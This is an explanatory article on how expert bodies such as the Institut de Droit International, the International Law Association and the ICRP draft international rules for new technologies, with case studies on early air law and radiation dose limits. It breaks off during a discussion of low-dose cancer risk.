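# Professional bodies that draft international technology rules before states do

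## How a text written by experts can become international law

For more than a century, groups of lawyers, scientists, doctors and engineers have drafted international rules for new technologies, including aircraft, radiation, spacecraft, gene editing, cyber operations and artificial intelligence (AI). In several cases they did so before governments had agreed on any rules. Such a group is a professional body if its members act as experts and not as their governments' delegates. It may be a permanent society or a committee that dissolves after one task. Its text is a private draft, meaning a set of proposed rules with no legal force of its own.

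Only states can give an expert text the force of international law. They have taken up some private drafts in whole or in part and ignored or rejected others.

### The bodies that write the drafts

Two associations of international lawyers, both dating from 1873, appear repeatedly in this history. Eleven jurists founded the Institut de Droit International (Institute of International Law) in Ghent that year. It is a small society that elects its own members, mostly professors, judges and legal advisers. A commission of members studies a subject, one or two rapporteurs write a report with draft articles, and a session of the whole society debates the text, amends it and votes on a resolution. At its session in Rabat in August 2025, the Institut debated the work of three commissions and adopted three resolutions. Two had narrower titles than the commissions' original projects. For example, a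 project on conferences of the parties to "a treaty" became a resolution covering only environmental agreements.

The International Law Association, which began in Brussels, has more than 5,000 members in over 65 national and regional branches. It admits anyone with an interest in its aims, including people from shipping, commerce and finance who are not lawyers. Its 15 or so international committees draft texts on subjects that include AI. A committee brings its report and a draft resolution to a conference held every two years, most recently in Vienna in August 2026, and the conference decides whether to adopt the resolution.

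A scientific academy, such as the Royal Society in London or the US National Academy of Sciences, appoints a committee to study a question. The committee tries to agree on a report, which outside reviewers criticise before it is published. The report usually lists findings and recommendations, which somebody else must turn into articles before they can go into a treaty.

Standards bodies write technical specifications that are voluntary unless a law or contract refers to them. At the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), committees of engineers prepare a draft and the national standards bodies vote on it. A draft passes if at least two thirds of the votes from countries taking an active part are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. Some of those national bodies are government agencies, so ISO is a borderline case of a professional body.

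A professional body's vote cannot bind a state, however large the majority. States make international law by consenting to rules or by generally accepting them. A foreign-ministry lawyer who votes for an Institut resolution does so as an individual and does not commit any government.

### Treaty, custom and soft law

A treaty is a written agreement that binds the states that join it. Customary international law consists of rules that are binding because states generally follow them and accept them as law. Custom can therefore bind a state that never signed a treaty, although most lawyers think a state is exempt if it persistently objected while the rule was forming.

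Soft law covers declarations, guidelines and codes that set out expectations without binding anyone legally. The line between soft law and treaties is under discussion at the International Law Commission, a body of 34 independent lawyers that the UN General Assembly set up in 1947 to codify international law and help develop it. Santalova (2026) reports in *The 77th Session of the ILC through the Eyes of Research Assistants* that the Commission provisionally defines a non-binding agreement as one in writing between states or international organisations "which, as such, does not create any rights or obligations" under international law. The words "as such" matter because a non-binding agreement can still have legal effects, for instance as evidence of how the parties to a treaty understand it.

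A private draft is weaker than most soft law, because no state has agreed to it even politically.

### Routes from draft to rule

An expert text most visibly becomes international law when diplomats use it as the basis for negotiating a treaty. The International Law Commission has an official channel for proposing this to the UN General Assembly. At its *Seventy-seventh Session (2026)*, members recommended that states negotiate a convention from their 17 draft articles on the immunity of state officials. For their 12 conclusions on general principles of law, they asked the Assembly only to take note of the text and annex it to a resolution. Private bodies have no such channel to the Assembly. The International Law Association has consultative status with some UN specialised agencies, so it can be heard but cannot vote. Otherwise, a private draft has to be introduced by a government, an international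 official, or a member of the body who also sits in the talks.

The UN General Assembly can also adopt an expert text in a resolution. On most matters a resolution is only a recommendation, but it can lead to a treaty, as the Assembly's 1963 declaration on outer space did. Near-unanimous support for a resolution can be evidence that states accept a rule as law.

National laws and private contracts can also give an expert text force without a new treaty. In 1877 the International Law Association, then under an earlier name, adopted rules in Antwerp for sharing the loss when a ship's master sacrifices cargo to save the voyage. Shipowners and merchants wrote later versions of these York-Antwerp Rules into their contracts, so courts can enforce the rules as part of those contracts. Technical standards can gain force in much the same way. Members of the World Trade Organization have also agreed,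 with exceptions, to base their technical regulations on relevant international standards where they exist, so a voluntary standard can carry some weight under a treaty even if the treaty's negotiators never saw it.

States can also follow a text on their own. Francis Lieber, a professor at Columbia, wrote rules of war for the Union army that President Lincoln issued in 1863. Jalloh (2025), in *Third report on subsidiary means for the determination of rules*, lists nine European countries, from Prussia in 1871 to Italy in 1896, whose own codes were inspired by Lieber's rules. A private draft lacks the president's signature that Lieber's text had, but it can become customary law in the same way, without a conference, if enough states adopt similar instructions and come to regard them as obligatory. Laboratories, hospitals or companies may also adopt a rule before governments do.

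Finally, judges can rely on an expert text when they decide a case. In 1999 the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's court for disputes between states, settled a river boundary between Botswana and Namibia. To explain where such a boundary runs, the court cited a text on river navigation that the Institut had adopted in Heidelberg in 1887.

### What courts may do with an expert text

Article 38(1) of the ICJ's Statute lists what the Court applies. Subparagraphs (a) to (c) cover treaties, custom and general principles of law. Subparagraph (d) adds, as subsidiary means, judicial decisions and "the teachings of the most highly qualified publicists of the various nations" (writers on international law). Subsidiary means help a court determine what the law is but do not create law. Jalloh notes that when a committee of jurists debated the clause in 1920, the Institut was the only learned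 society anyone mentioned.

The ICJ rarely cites texts written by experts. Jalloh cites a study by Sondre Torp Helmersen which found that the Court had referred to teachings in only seven of more than 155 cases over about seventy years. Citation counts probably understate their use, since states quote scholars heavily in their pleadings and judges read them without saying so. Arbitral tribunals and claims commissions have cited such texts more openly, and they made eight of the nine decisions that Jalloh uses to show reliance on the work of private groups. Five of the nine concern how to interpret treaties, and the others concern rivers, bankruptcy and war damage. None depended on a rule for a new technology, so they are poor evidence that courts will enforce rules that experts propose for new technologies.

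The International Law Commission took up subsidiary means in 2022 and appointed Charles Chernor Jalloh, one of its members, as Special Rapporteur, the person who prepares the reports and proposes the text. The texts, which the Commission calls draft conclusions, are guidance for judges and lawyers and would not themselves be a treaty. Draft conclusion 3 settles the basic point that subsidiary means are not a source of international law. The International Law Commission's *Subsidiary means for the determination of rules of international law* (2025) also contains two lists of criteria that matter for private drafts:

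- For all subsidiary means, including teachings, the criteria are representativeness, quality of reasoning, the expertise of those involved, how far they agreed, how states and others received the work, and any mandate that the body held.
- For expert bodies there are five more: the character and normative value of the work, the method behind it, whether it is still relevant after later developments, how far the members are competent in international law, and how the body selected them.

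In January 2025 Jalloh proposed a separate conclusion for private expert groups. Under his draft conclusion 9, texts by individuals or groups "organized independently of State or international organization involvement" could serve as subsidiary means, and he classed them as teachings. Bodies that states had created or empowered, such as the Commission and the committees that monitor human rights treaties, would have their own conclusion because states were involved in their work.

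In May 2025, the International Law Commission's Drafting Committee dropped the division between public and private expert bodies. According to the Commission's *Provisional summary record of the 3727th meeting* (2025), members thought that the line could be hard to draw in practice and that the rigour of the work mattered more. Draft conclusion 10 now covers all "bodies consisting of experts serving in their personal capacity". The committee meant it to include the Institut and the International Law Association as well as the Red Cross, the human rights committees and the Commission itself. It excludes bodies whose members represent their governments.

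Under the draft conclusions, private associations gained a place in the same category as the UN's own codifiers, but that category is no longer teachings, the only kind of expert writing that Article 38 names. Teachings "are" a subsidiary means, while the works of expert bodies "may serve as" one. The criterion of legal competence also puts scientists at a disadvantage. A rule on gene editing written by geneticists might be excellent and still carry less weight in court than one written by lawyers, at least on this criterion.

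Some members of the Drafting Committee wanted the text to include a criterion on how far a work is meant to state existing law. Others replied that not every expert body tries to do that, and the committee left the point to the commentary. The criterion is important for new technologies because early drafts often propose law that does not exist yet. A court would have good reason to discount such drafts, but a treaty conference might find them more useful for the same reason.

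Jalloh and his colleagues have also had to consider whose teachings count. The highest-placed scholar from the Global South comes fourteenth in Helmersen's ranking of the scholars ICJ judges cite most. In *The ILC study on teachings as subsidiary means*, Borda, Mandelbaum and Pelliconi (2026) regard the lack of diversity as systemic and argue for a more pluralist reading of the clause. Draft conclusion 8 gives particular weight to views shared across legal systems and regions, and includes gender and linguistic diversity when assessing representativeness.

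The UN's funding crisis shortened the International Law Commission's 2025 session, and the Commission postponed adopting the draft conclusions because it had no time to translate and consider the commentaries. Its members adopted the 13 draft conclusions on first reading on 27 April 2026 and completed the commentaries between 21 and 23 July (International Law Commission, *Daily Bulletin*, 2026). Governments have until 1 December 2027 to comment, so a second and final reading is unlikely before 2028, and the wording may still change.

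### Telling influence from resemblance

A private draft has influenced states if a change in what they adopted or did can be traced to it. Finding that a later rule resembles the draft shows much less. Suppose an association of marine engineers publishes draft rules for crewless cargo ships in 2030, and one article requires every ship to broadcast its position every ten minutes. In 2033, forty states sign a treaty with the same ten-minute rule. But the world's busiest ports had demanded a ten-minute broadcast since 2027, and the engineers and the diplomats had both copied it from the ports, so the treaty would have read the same without the association.

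Matching wording is therefore most convincing when the phrase is unusual, or the number arbitrary, and no earlier text contains it. In the laws of war, for example, governments negotiated a declaration on land warfare in Brussels in 1874, which drew on Lieber's code. The Institut studied that declaration before it wrote its own manual on the subject, which it adopted at Oxford in 1880 and intended as a basis for national legislation. States then adopted conventions on land warfare at The Hague in 1899 and 1907. Jalloh calls the manual enormously influential, but a sentence that appears in both the manual and the conventions may come from the Brussels declaration.

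Timing can more easily rule out an expert draft's influence on a treaty than prove it. A draft can influence governments only if it appears before they decide their positions, which may be long before they sign anything. A historian may therefore learn more from the date of a delegation's instructions than from the date of the treaty.

A private body's text can reach an official one through people who work in both. The overlap can be large. At Rabat in 2025, the Institut named as new members or associates six people who were then sitting on the International Law Commission. Olufemi Elias, who became a vice-president at the same session, joined the Commission in May 2026. Such people can bring a text from either body to the other, and a government adviser may already have brought the ministry's preferred wording into the private body.

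Official acknowledgement is better evidence of a draft's influence, especially when a negotiating record shows delegates working from the draft or a delegate explaining why a clause came from it. A polite mention in a preamble is much weaker evidence. A lack of acknowledgement also proves little, because the ICJ seldom names the scholars its judges read.

The hardest part of assessing a private draft's influence is judging what would probably have happened without it. If the leading states already had similar domestic laws, or an official committee was already working on the same rule, the draft may have changed only the date or the wording. That would still be a modest influence. Governments' conduct needs a separate check, because they can adopt an expert's sentence and then ignore it.

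### Why governments might listen

The best-known explanation comes from the political scientist Peter Haas, who described "epistemic communities" in the journal *International Organization* in 1992. These are networks of professionals with recognised expertise who share values, beliefs about cause and effect, standards for judging evidence, and a policy aim. Haas argued that governments turn to these networks when they face a technical problem they do not understand, and that the experts then shape how officials define the problem and which solutions they consider. This influence lasts if members gain posts in ministries and international agencies. If Haas is right, drafts should succeed most often when the experts agree, governments are uncertain, and some of the experts hold official positions. Experts who split publicly should lose most of their influence.

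Other scholars would give expert knowledge less credit for a draft's success. Thomas Schelling's work on bargaining in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) suggests that a finished draft may succeed because it already exists. Parties who want an agreement and could accept several versions of it tend to settle on the one that stands out. If so, a private draft should do well on matters like units and thresholds, where having a common rule matters more than which rule it is, and badly where states want opposite things.

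Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink argued in 1998 that "norm entrepreneurs" play the main part. These are committed advocates who persuade a first group, often around a third of all states, after which others join partly for their reputation. In Finnemore and Sikkink's account, persistence and campaigning matter more than the quality of the drafting.

Daniel Drezner, who is more sceptical, argued in *All Politics Is Global* (2007) that international regulation follows the interests of the great powers and that other actors mostly have only minor influence. If he is right, governments considering private drafts pick the experts whose advice suits them. A case could count against his view if a powerful state accepted a professional body's rule that it had first opposed, or that made it give up something it wanted.

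## Aircraft: the lawyers proposed free skies and states chose sovereignty, 1902–1919

Balloons raised the first questions about international law in the air. During the siege of Paris in 1870–71, Prussian troops forced down a balloon carrying an Englishman named Worth, who had incriminating documents. Otto von Bismarck, the Prussian leader, at first ordered Worth shot as a spy. *Right of Innocent Passage* (Macbrayne, 1956) traces the long dispute over who controls the air to that order.

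States had agreed on very little about aircraft by 1902. Austria-Hungary and Germany exchanged notes in 1898 about military balloons that drifted over their frontier. The Hague Peace Conference of 1899 banned the dropping of explosives from balloons, but only for five years.

### Fauchille's draft code

Paul Fauchille, a French jurist who edited an international law review, proposed in 1900 that the Institut de Droit International study the legal position of balloons. At its Brussels session in 1902, a year before the Wright brothers flew, he presented a draft code of 32 articles. *Air Freedom* (English, 1931) prints a translation of Article 7, which begins "The Air is free" and leaves states only the rights they need for self-preservation, covering espionage, customs, health controls and defence.

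Fauchille also wanted a protective zone below 1,500 metres, where foreign craft could fly only to land or take off, because a passenger with a camera could photograph forts from that height. He later lowered the limit to 500 metres and proposed a general ban on aerial photography without the state's permission.

The Institut de Droit International first adopted his principle in a text about radio, the *Régime de la télégraphie sans fil* (1906). Article 1 repeats the opening of his Article 7 almost word for word. Article 3, however, allowed any state to block radio waves above its territory, as high as was useful, if its security required this. John Westlake, a Cambridge professor, had proposed instead that each state would be sovereign over its air but would have to allow innocent passage, meaning harmless transit. *The International Law of Aerial Space*, an article in the *American Journal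 of International Law*, gives the vote for free air as 14 to 9, while Macbrayne reports that Westlake's theory lost by 10 to 6. The experts had split publicly four years before governments met to discuss the subject.

### Open sea, territory or a compromise

The case for free air drew on the argument for free seas. In 1609 the Dutch jurist Hugo Grotius had argued that nobody could own the sea because nobody could enclose or occupy it, and ships did not use it up by sailing on it. Ernest Nys, a Belgian member of the Institut, applied this reasoning to the air without restriction. He regarded an aircraft as a ship on the high seas, still part of its home country wherever it flew. Nys rejected even Fauchille's right of self-preservation, because he expected protective regulations to eliminate the freedom.

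Johanna Lycklama à Nijeholt, a Dutch jurist, replied that the argument confused air with airspace. A state cannot hold on to a moving gas, but it can rule the space that the gas fills. Sovereignty does not require continuous occupation either. As English reports, the British lawyer Arnold McNair later pointed out that a state can be sovereign over a huge desert if it can keep order there and repel attacks.

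Sir Erle Richards, who lectured on the question at Oxford in 1912, argued that, because of gravity, anything that happens in the air can affect the ground below. A state that could not control its air therefore could not fully control its land. Treating the air like the sea would also have let foreign airships carry bombs or cameras over a country, just as warships could cross the high seas.

Fauchille's protective zone was meant to deal with these dangers. Harold Hazeltine, who lectured on air law in London, objected that most aircraft would have to fly in this low zone, so the proposal would take away most of the freedom it gave pilots.

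The two possible compromises were free air limited by a state's right to protect itself and state sovereignty limited by a right of innocent passage. Fauchille argued in 1910 that they led to the same practical results. Van der Linden, a Dutch delegate, answered that they put the burden of proof on different parties. If the air was free, a state that turned back a foreign balloon would have to show that the balloon was dangerous. A sovereign state could refuse entry without giving a reason, unless the pilot could show a right of passage.

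### Why the 1910 conference failed

By then governments had practical reasons to meet. At least ten German balloons landed in France in 1908, carrying more than 25 people, most of them officers. In March 1909 Georges Clemenceau, the French prime minister, told officials to hold foreign balloons until their pilots paid customs duty, and to find out whether the pilots had been spying. France then invited other European governments to a conference, which ran from 18 May to 29 June 1910, according to ICAO, the UN's civil aviation agency.

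In March 1910 Fauchille gave the Institut new articles under which air traffic, rather than the air itself, was free. States kept the rights they needed to protect their own security and their inhabitants' persons and property. He said he had deliberately left open whether states were sovereign over the air. He then took the same position at the diplomatic conference, where Macbrayne believes he wrote the French statement. Louis Renault, another French member of the Institut, presided over the conference.

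Fauchille's wording reached the official draft. The Spectator's *The Laws of the Air* (1910) summarises the draft's third chapter as granting freedom of international air traffic, subject to restrictions needed for the safety of each state and "of the persons and property of the inhabitants". That is very close to Fauchille's text from a few weeks earlier, and he was there to promote it. This is the best evidence in the episode that a private draft influenced an official one, but the official draft never became a treaty.

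The delegates completed most of a convention with 55 articles and three annexes, but could not agree on Articles 19 and 20, which dealt with the admission of foreign aircraft. Germany wanted each state to treat other members' aircraft like its own, while Britain wanted to keep the power to close its airspace to foreigners. The dispute had military stakes. In April, Lord Montagu had told the House of Lords that Germany had as many airships as all other states combined. Admiral Gamble, who led the British delegation, proposed an adjournment on 29 June. When the conference met again on 29 November, the British ambassador moved to adjourn it indefinitely.

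Accounts differ on whether the dispute was really about sovereignty. In a secret report, Britain's Committee of Imperial Defence, which advised the prime minister, blamed the breakdown on a German theory that the air was free to all. John Cobb Cooper, a historian of air law, later concluded that the delegates largely agreed that usable airspace was part of a state's territory, and that the real obstacle was equal treatment. Sand, Freitas and Pratt follow Cooper in *An Historical Survey of International Air Law before the Second World War*. So does Macbrayne, who notes that the German draft offered entry only to aircraft of states that joined the treaty, which made sense only if states controlled their air. Cooper's reading fits the German proposals better. The British committee was arguing for a new law to assert sovereignty, and probably oversimplified its opponents' position.

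### Private drafts after the conference

The Institut de Droit International returned to aircraft at Madrid in April 1911, with Fauchille and Nys as rapporteurs. The resulting text, *Le régime juridique des aérostats* (1911), is about a page long. It gives every aircraft one nationality, that of the country where it is registered, and requires identifying marks. International air traffic is free, but states may take measures to protect their own security and that of their inhabitants. War in the air is lawful only if it endangers civilians no more than war on land or at sea. *Meeting of the Institute of International Law at Madrid, 1911*, an editorial in the *American Journal of International Law*, describes the text as general principles for later sessions to complete.

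The Comité juridique international de l'aviation, a group of lawyers founded in Paris in 1909, was more ambitious. Its national committees helped it prepare an international code of the air, and it held congresses in Paris, Geneva and Frankfurt between 1911 and 1913. The International Law Association set up its own aviation committee in 1912 and took a position closer to that of governments. At Madrid in 1913 it resolved that each state could restrict or prohibit flights over its territory as it thought proper, but that, subject to that right, states ought to grant passage to aircraft of every nation.

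By 1913 a government could therefore find an expert text supporting either free skies or sovereignty, but it had nowhere to introduce one because the official talks had stopped. Another group of air lawyers tried to restart the talks through the Belgian government that year and failed.

### What states adopted in 1919

The Paris Peace Conference appointed an aeronautical commission of Allied states in 1919. The US Senate's *International Air Navigation* (1919) contains the text of the convention that the commission's members agreed on. Under Article 1, every state has "complete and exclusive sovereignty" over the air above its territory and territorial waters. Under Article 2, each member promises innocent passage in peacetime to other members' aircraft if they meet the convention's conditions. States signed the convention on 13 October 1919, and it came into force in July 1922.

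Westlake's proposal, which the Institut had voted down in 1906, resembles the 1919 arrangement more closely than any other private proposal. The resemblance does not prove influence, because innocent passage was already a familiar idea in the law of the sea. Westlake's right of passage would have been part of general international law, while the 1919 right existed only between states that had joined the treaty.

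The convention did adopt one rule that Germany had wanted in 1910. Under Article 3, a state could close areas of its territory for military reasons or public safety, but it had to keep its own private aircraft out too. Britain, which had stopped the 1910 conference over equal treatment, accepted this rule in 1919.

On technical matters, the 1919 convention was much closer to the earlier texts. The table compares it with the Madrid resolution and the 1910 draft as The Spectator described it.

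| Subject | Institut, 1911 | Official draft, 1910 | Convention, 1919 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nationality | One only, from registration | Covered in the first chapter | One only, from registration |
| Who may register | Each state decides | Not described | Only nationals of the registering state |
| Register | No common rules | States exchange lists every January | States exchange entries every month |
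| Marks | Required | Required, and large | Nationality and registration marks required |
| Pilots | No rule | Certificate required | Certificate and licence required |
| Airworthiness | No rule | Not described | Certificate required |

The Madrid resolution cannot be the source of the rules on pilots and airworthiness, because it contains no such rules. It is also a doubtful source for the rule on nationality, because the Institut adopted it after the diplomats had drafted their own rules, and both groups could copy from shipping, where registration, marks and certificates for masters were already normal. Fauchille's own draft for the 1910 conference took a different approach, making nationality depend on who owned the aircraft (Kuhn, 1920, *International Aerial Navigation and the Peace Conference*). The 1919 convention kept some of that idea by allowing only nationals to register aircraft.

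Sand and colleagues write that the convention took provisions from early writers such as Fauchille and from participants in the 1910 conference, but they do not match particular clauses to particular drafts. They do name three principles that the delegates agreed in 1910 and that reappeared in 1919:

- a state may set up prohibited zones;
- it may reserve domestic traffic for its own aircraft;
- international airlines need the consent of the states they fly over.

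Fauchille's March 1910 articles also had closed zones around fortifications, but governments would have wanted those without a jurist's suggestion. The German delegation also brought a complete draft convention to Paris, including rules on nationality that Macbrayne admires. The technical rules therefore most likely reached the 1919 convention through the diplomats' 1910 draft. Fauchille was one contributor to that draft, and the surviving resemblance is too general to show how much of it was his.

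### Did the war decide the matter?

Several governments leaned towards sovereignty well before 1914, although *Economic Regulation of Air Transport* gives the usual explanation that the outbreak of war ended the argument because states closed their frontiers for security. Russian guards shot down a German balloon in 1904, which turned out to be outside Russian territory, and fired on others that crossed the border in 1910. After the Paris conference adjourned, the British government drafted a bill whose preamble asserted sovereignty over the air. The Committee of Imperial Defence recorded that officials wanted the bill partly to persuade smaller countries to follow. Parliament did not have time to take up the bill and passed a short safety law in 1911 instead.

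France and Germany reached a similar result by agreement. In July 1913 they exchanged letters that let private aircraft cross their frontier under set conditions, with prohibited zones and separate rules for military aircraft. Sand and colleagues treat this as implicit recognition of sovereignty. That seems right, because two states that regarded the air as free would not have needed each other's permission.

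The neutral states also acted too early to have learned the rule from the war. The Netherlands prohibited flights over its territory on 3 August 1914, and Switzerland did the same five days later. Dutch forces later shot down aircraft that ignored the ban.

The war still made a difference. When Britain apologised in 1914 for violating Swiss airspace, it added that it was not recognising any sovereignty over the air, so even the strongest advocate of sovereignty did not yet accept the rule when it was inconvenient. By 1918 neutral states had protested so consistently that sovereignty was hard to deny. Britain also ended the war with about 22,000 aircraft and a new interest in commercial flying. Two weeks after the armistice, the Otago Daily Times' *Aerial Navigation* (1918) reported that a British government committee wanted an immediate international conference and, repeating a proposal in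 the 1910 bill, a law asserting the Crown's sovereignty over the air. Without the war, states would probably still have chosen sovereignty, perhaps later and with a more generous right of passage, because Germany would have had a seat at the talks.

States have kept to the rule of sovereignty in Article 1, and the Chicago Convention of 1944, which still governs civil aviation, repeats it. They kept less closely to the promise of passage in Article 2. Britain understood that article to allow transit without prior permission, but in the late 1920s Belgium and Persia refused to let the British airline Imperial Airways cross their territory without it. When the chief British delegate pleaded for more freedom of passage at a conference in 1929, he lost by 27 votes to 4. A protocol that year also removed the rule that a state must keep its own aircraft out of the zones it closed to foreign ones.

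By 1927 the Institut de Droit International had abandoned Fauchille's idea of free air. Article 1 of its *La navigation aérienne internationale* (1927) leaves each state to regulate the use of the air above its territory, taking account of international traffic and its own security. The idea came up again once lawyers began to discuss the freedom of outer space.

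## Radiation: dose limits set by a radiologists' committee since 1928

The radiologists who met in Stockholm in 1928 had an easier start than the air lawyers, who had divided over a principle on which governments also held strong views. No treaty covered radiation, few governments regulated it, and radiologists themselves were among the people it had hurt most visibly.

Wilhelm Röntgen discovered X-rays in 1895, and within months people who worked with them reported burns and hair loss. The first tubes had no shielding, and slow photographic plates required long exposures, so some patients lost their hair where the beam entered. Operators often tested a tube by holding a hand in front of it. Many developed dermatitis, and later ulcers or skin cancer. Clarence Dally, who worked on X-rays for Thomas Edison, died in 1904 after surgeons amputated both his arms. In 1921 the London radiologist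 Ironside Bruce died of a blood disease that colleagues blamed on radiation, and British doctors and physicists formed a protection committee.

### The Stockholm committee

The second International Congress of Radiology, held in Stockholm in 1928, created the International X-ray and Radium Protection Committee. The Swedish physicist Rolf Sievert chaired the committee, which became the International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP) in 1950.

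The committee's first recommendations contained no dose limit, because the same congress had only just agreed on a unit for measuring X-rays. They covered working conditions and the thickness of lead shielding. Staff were to work no more than seven hours a day and five days a week, take at least a month's holiday a year, and spend their days off outdoors as much as possible. Much of this came from advice that the British committee had issued in 1921, which the profession now adopted internationally.

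The congress had no authority over any hospital, but many of the doctors who attended ran X-ray departments and could apply the advice there. Some members also had links to government. Lauriston Taylor, a physicist at the US National Bureau of Standards, joined the committee in 1928, led its American counterpart for decades, and helped to revive the international committee after the Second World War.

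### From a tolerance dose to a yearly limit

The early limits used the roentgen, which measures how strongly X-rays ionise air. The modern unit is the sievert (Sv), which measures the dose to a person, weighted for the type of radiation and the sensitivity of the organs it reaches. Doses at work are usually a few millisieverts (mSv), or thousandths of a sievert. Natural sources give the average person about 2.4 mSv a year. American rules still use the rem, and 5 rem equals 50 mSv.

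| Year | Limit for workers, whole body | Rough equivalent per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1934 | 0.2 roentgen a day | 500 mSv |
| 1950 | 0.3 roentgen a week, measured in air | 150 mSv |
| 1958 | Average of 5 rem a year from the age of 18 | 50 mSv |
| 1977 | 50 mSv in any year | 50 mSv |
| 1990 | Average of 20 mSv a year over five years, with no more than 50 mSv in any one year | 20 mSv |

The 1934 figure was a "tolerance dose", an amount that a healthy person could supposedly absorb every working day without harm. It grew out of a 1925 proposal by the physicist Arthur Mutscheller, who had estimated the exposure of X-ray staff with no apparent injury. He suggested a monthly limit of a hundredth of the dose that reddens skin. The American committee, working from much the same evidence, chose 0.1 roentgen a day in 1934, half the international figure.

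Confidence in a safe dose faded after the war. Geneticists had shown that radiation causes mutations, and doctors found extra cases of leukaemia among survivors of the atomic bombs. The committee stopped calling its limits tolerance doses and began advising employers to go below them. By 1958 it recommended keeping doses "as low as practicable".

In 1977 the ICRP separated two kinds of harm. Tissue effects, such as skin burns, appear only above a threshold dose, so a limit below the threshold prevents them. Stochastic effects, chiefly cancer, occur at random, and a higher dose makes them more likely but not more severe. To compare exposures of different organs, the ICRP introduced the effective dose, which converts a dose to one organ into the whole-body dose that would carry the same overall risk. The lungs, for example, have a weighting factor of 0.12, so 10 mSv to the lungs alone is an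 effective dose of 1.2 mSv.

By 1990 researchers had recalculated the doses at Hiroshima and Nagasaki and followed the survivors for longer. The ICRP raised its estimate of workers' risk of fatal cancer from about 1% per sievert to about 4%. For a worker who received 50 mSv in a year, the estimated risk rose from 1 in 2,000 to 1 in 500. At the new limit of 20 mSv it was 1 in 1,250, which was still higher than the risk the ICRP had accepted in 1977, because the limit had fallen by less than the risk estimate had risen.

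A dose limit such as 20 mSv depends on a judgement about how much risk a worker should tolerate, as well as on biology. NERIS, a European network for nuclear emergency planning, describes the ICRP's system as combining science with value judgements about ethics, experience and what society expects.

### Three principles and a straight line

The ICRP applies three principles:

- Justification means that any decision that changes people's exposure should do more good than harm.
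- Optimisation means keeping doses as low as reasonably achievable, taking economic and social factors into account. Regulators often call this ALARA, from the initials of the phrase.
- Dose limitation means that no individual's total dose from regulated sources should exceed the limit. The limits do not apply to patients, since a doctor has to weigh a scan or a course of radiotherapy against its benefit to the same person.

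Suppose a new shield would cost a hospital $100,000 and spare ten workers 1 mSv a year each for ten years. The group would avoid a total of 0.1 Sv, which at a 4% risk of death per sievert would prevent 0.004 deaths. On these figures alone, few people would call the shield reasonable at $100,000, but most would at $500. The principle doesn't settle cases between those prices, so employers and inspectors have to use judgement.

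The calculation depends on the linear no-threshold model, which assumes that cancer risk rises in proportion to dose, even at the lowest doses. If there were a safe threshold, employers could stop spending money on protection once doses fell below it. Under the model, every reduction brings some benefit, however small, so employers can stop only when doses are as low as "reasonably" achievable.

### How 20 millisieverts became law

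The 1990 limit for workers became enforceable in Germany in four steps:

1. The ICRP adopted the limit in November 1990 and kept it when it revised its general recommendations in 2007.
2. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), an intergovernmental body in Vienna, put the same figures into its safety standards in 1996. The current version, from 2014, has an average of 20 mSv a year over five consecutive years and a maximum of 50 mSv in any one. The standards bind the IAEA's own operations and states that accept its help, and other states may follow them voluntarily.
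3. Euratom, the atomic energy community to which every EU country belongs, issued directives in 1996 and 2013. The first allowed 100 mSv over five years with a maximum of 50 mSv in one. The second tightened this to 20 mSv in any single year, unless the national authority permits up to 50 mSv in special circumstances and the five-year average stays within 20 mSv.
4. Germany had already lowered its limit to 20 mSv in 2001. Its Radiation Protection Act of 2017 repeats the limit, and lets the authority allow 50 mSv in a single year if the five-year total stays within 100 mSv. An employer who goes over the limit breaks German law.

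The first text in this chain was private, and each later one had more legal force. This is similar to how some laws, including some AI laws, refer to technical standards, except that here officials wrote the numbers into their own texts at every stage.

The evidence that the ICRP influenced these later texts is much stronger than in the aviation case. A five-year average of 20 mSv with a one-year maximum of 50 mSv is an unusual and fairly arbitrary combination, and it appears in all four places. The IAEA's governing board also decided in 1960 to base the agency's standards on the ICRP's recommendations as far as possible. In 2011, after new evidence on cataracts, the ICRP cut its recommended limit for the lens of the eye from 150 mSv a year to an average of 20 mSv, and both the IAEA and Euratom had adopted the lower figure by the end of 2013.

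Limits would probably still have fallen in some countries without the ICRP. Britain's official advisers recommended in 1987 that workers' doses should average no more than 15 mSv a year, three years before the ICRP lowered its own limit. The ICRP's main contribution was to get dozens of governments to use the same limit.

The committee also supplied wording for a treaty. Under Article 15 of the Convention on Nuclear Safety of 1994, states must keep radiation doses from nuclear installations as low as reasonably achievable and within "prescribed national dose limits". The treaty therefore binds its members to the principle of optimisation but lets each country set its own limits.

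Compliance has mostly been good. The UN estimates that the average dose to nuclear fuel workers fell from about 4.4 mSv a year in the late 1970s to about 1 mSv by 2000, partly because of better equipment. Both figures are far below the limits. The limits are harder to keep in emergencies, for which the ICRP allows higher doses. In March 2011 Japan raised its emergency limit for workers from 100 to 250 mSv so they could keep fighting the Fukushima accident, and six workers still exceeded it.

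### Why the United States kept 50

American regulators followed the ICRP more slowly and selectively. The Atomic Energy Commission issued radiation standards in 1957, and its successor as the licensing authority, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), did not adopt most of the ICRP's 1977 recommendations until 1991. As the NRC recounts in *Reforming and Modernizing the NRC's Radiation Protection Framework* (2026), it also adopted the ICRP's newer, stricter advice on doses to the public. But it kept the 50 mSv limit for workers, citing its regulatory experience.

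The issue returned after the ICRP revised its recommendations in 2007. NRC staff proposed bringing the US rules closer to them, but in 2012 the commissioners refused to prepare a case for a lower worker limit. They let staff work on updating the methods for calculating doses. When the NRC asked for comments on the plan in 2014, it received 90 individual responses and about 3,000 form letters. Most opposed the plan, largely because the writers doubted that the safety benefits would justify the cost. The NRC dropped the project in December 2016 after concluding that the existing rules gave adequate protection.

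The NRC did not object to the ICRP's method, and its staff wanted closer alignment. But its commissioners did not think a lower dose limit was worth the cost, and no treaty required them to adopt one.

### The dispute over low doses

In the atomic bomb survivors, cancer risk rises in proportion to dose down to about 100 mSv. Below that, the ordinary variation in cancer rates hides any effect. If 10,000 people each received 10 mSv, radiation would kill about five of them, on the ICRP's estimate of about 5% per sievert for the general population. About 2,000 would die of solid cancers anyway, according to a US estimate quoted by the NRC, and chance could easily move that total by 40 either way. By a standard statistical calculation, researchers would need about ten million exposed people, and as many unexposed, to reliably detect an increase of five deaths per 10,000.

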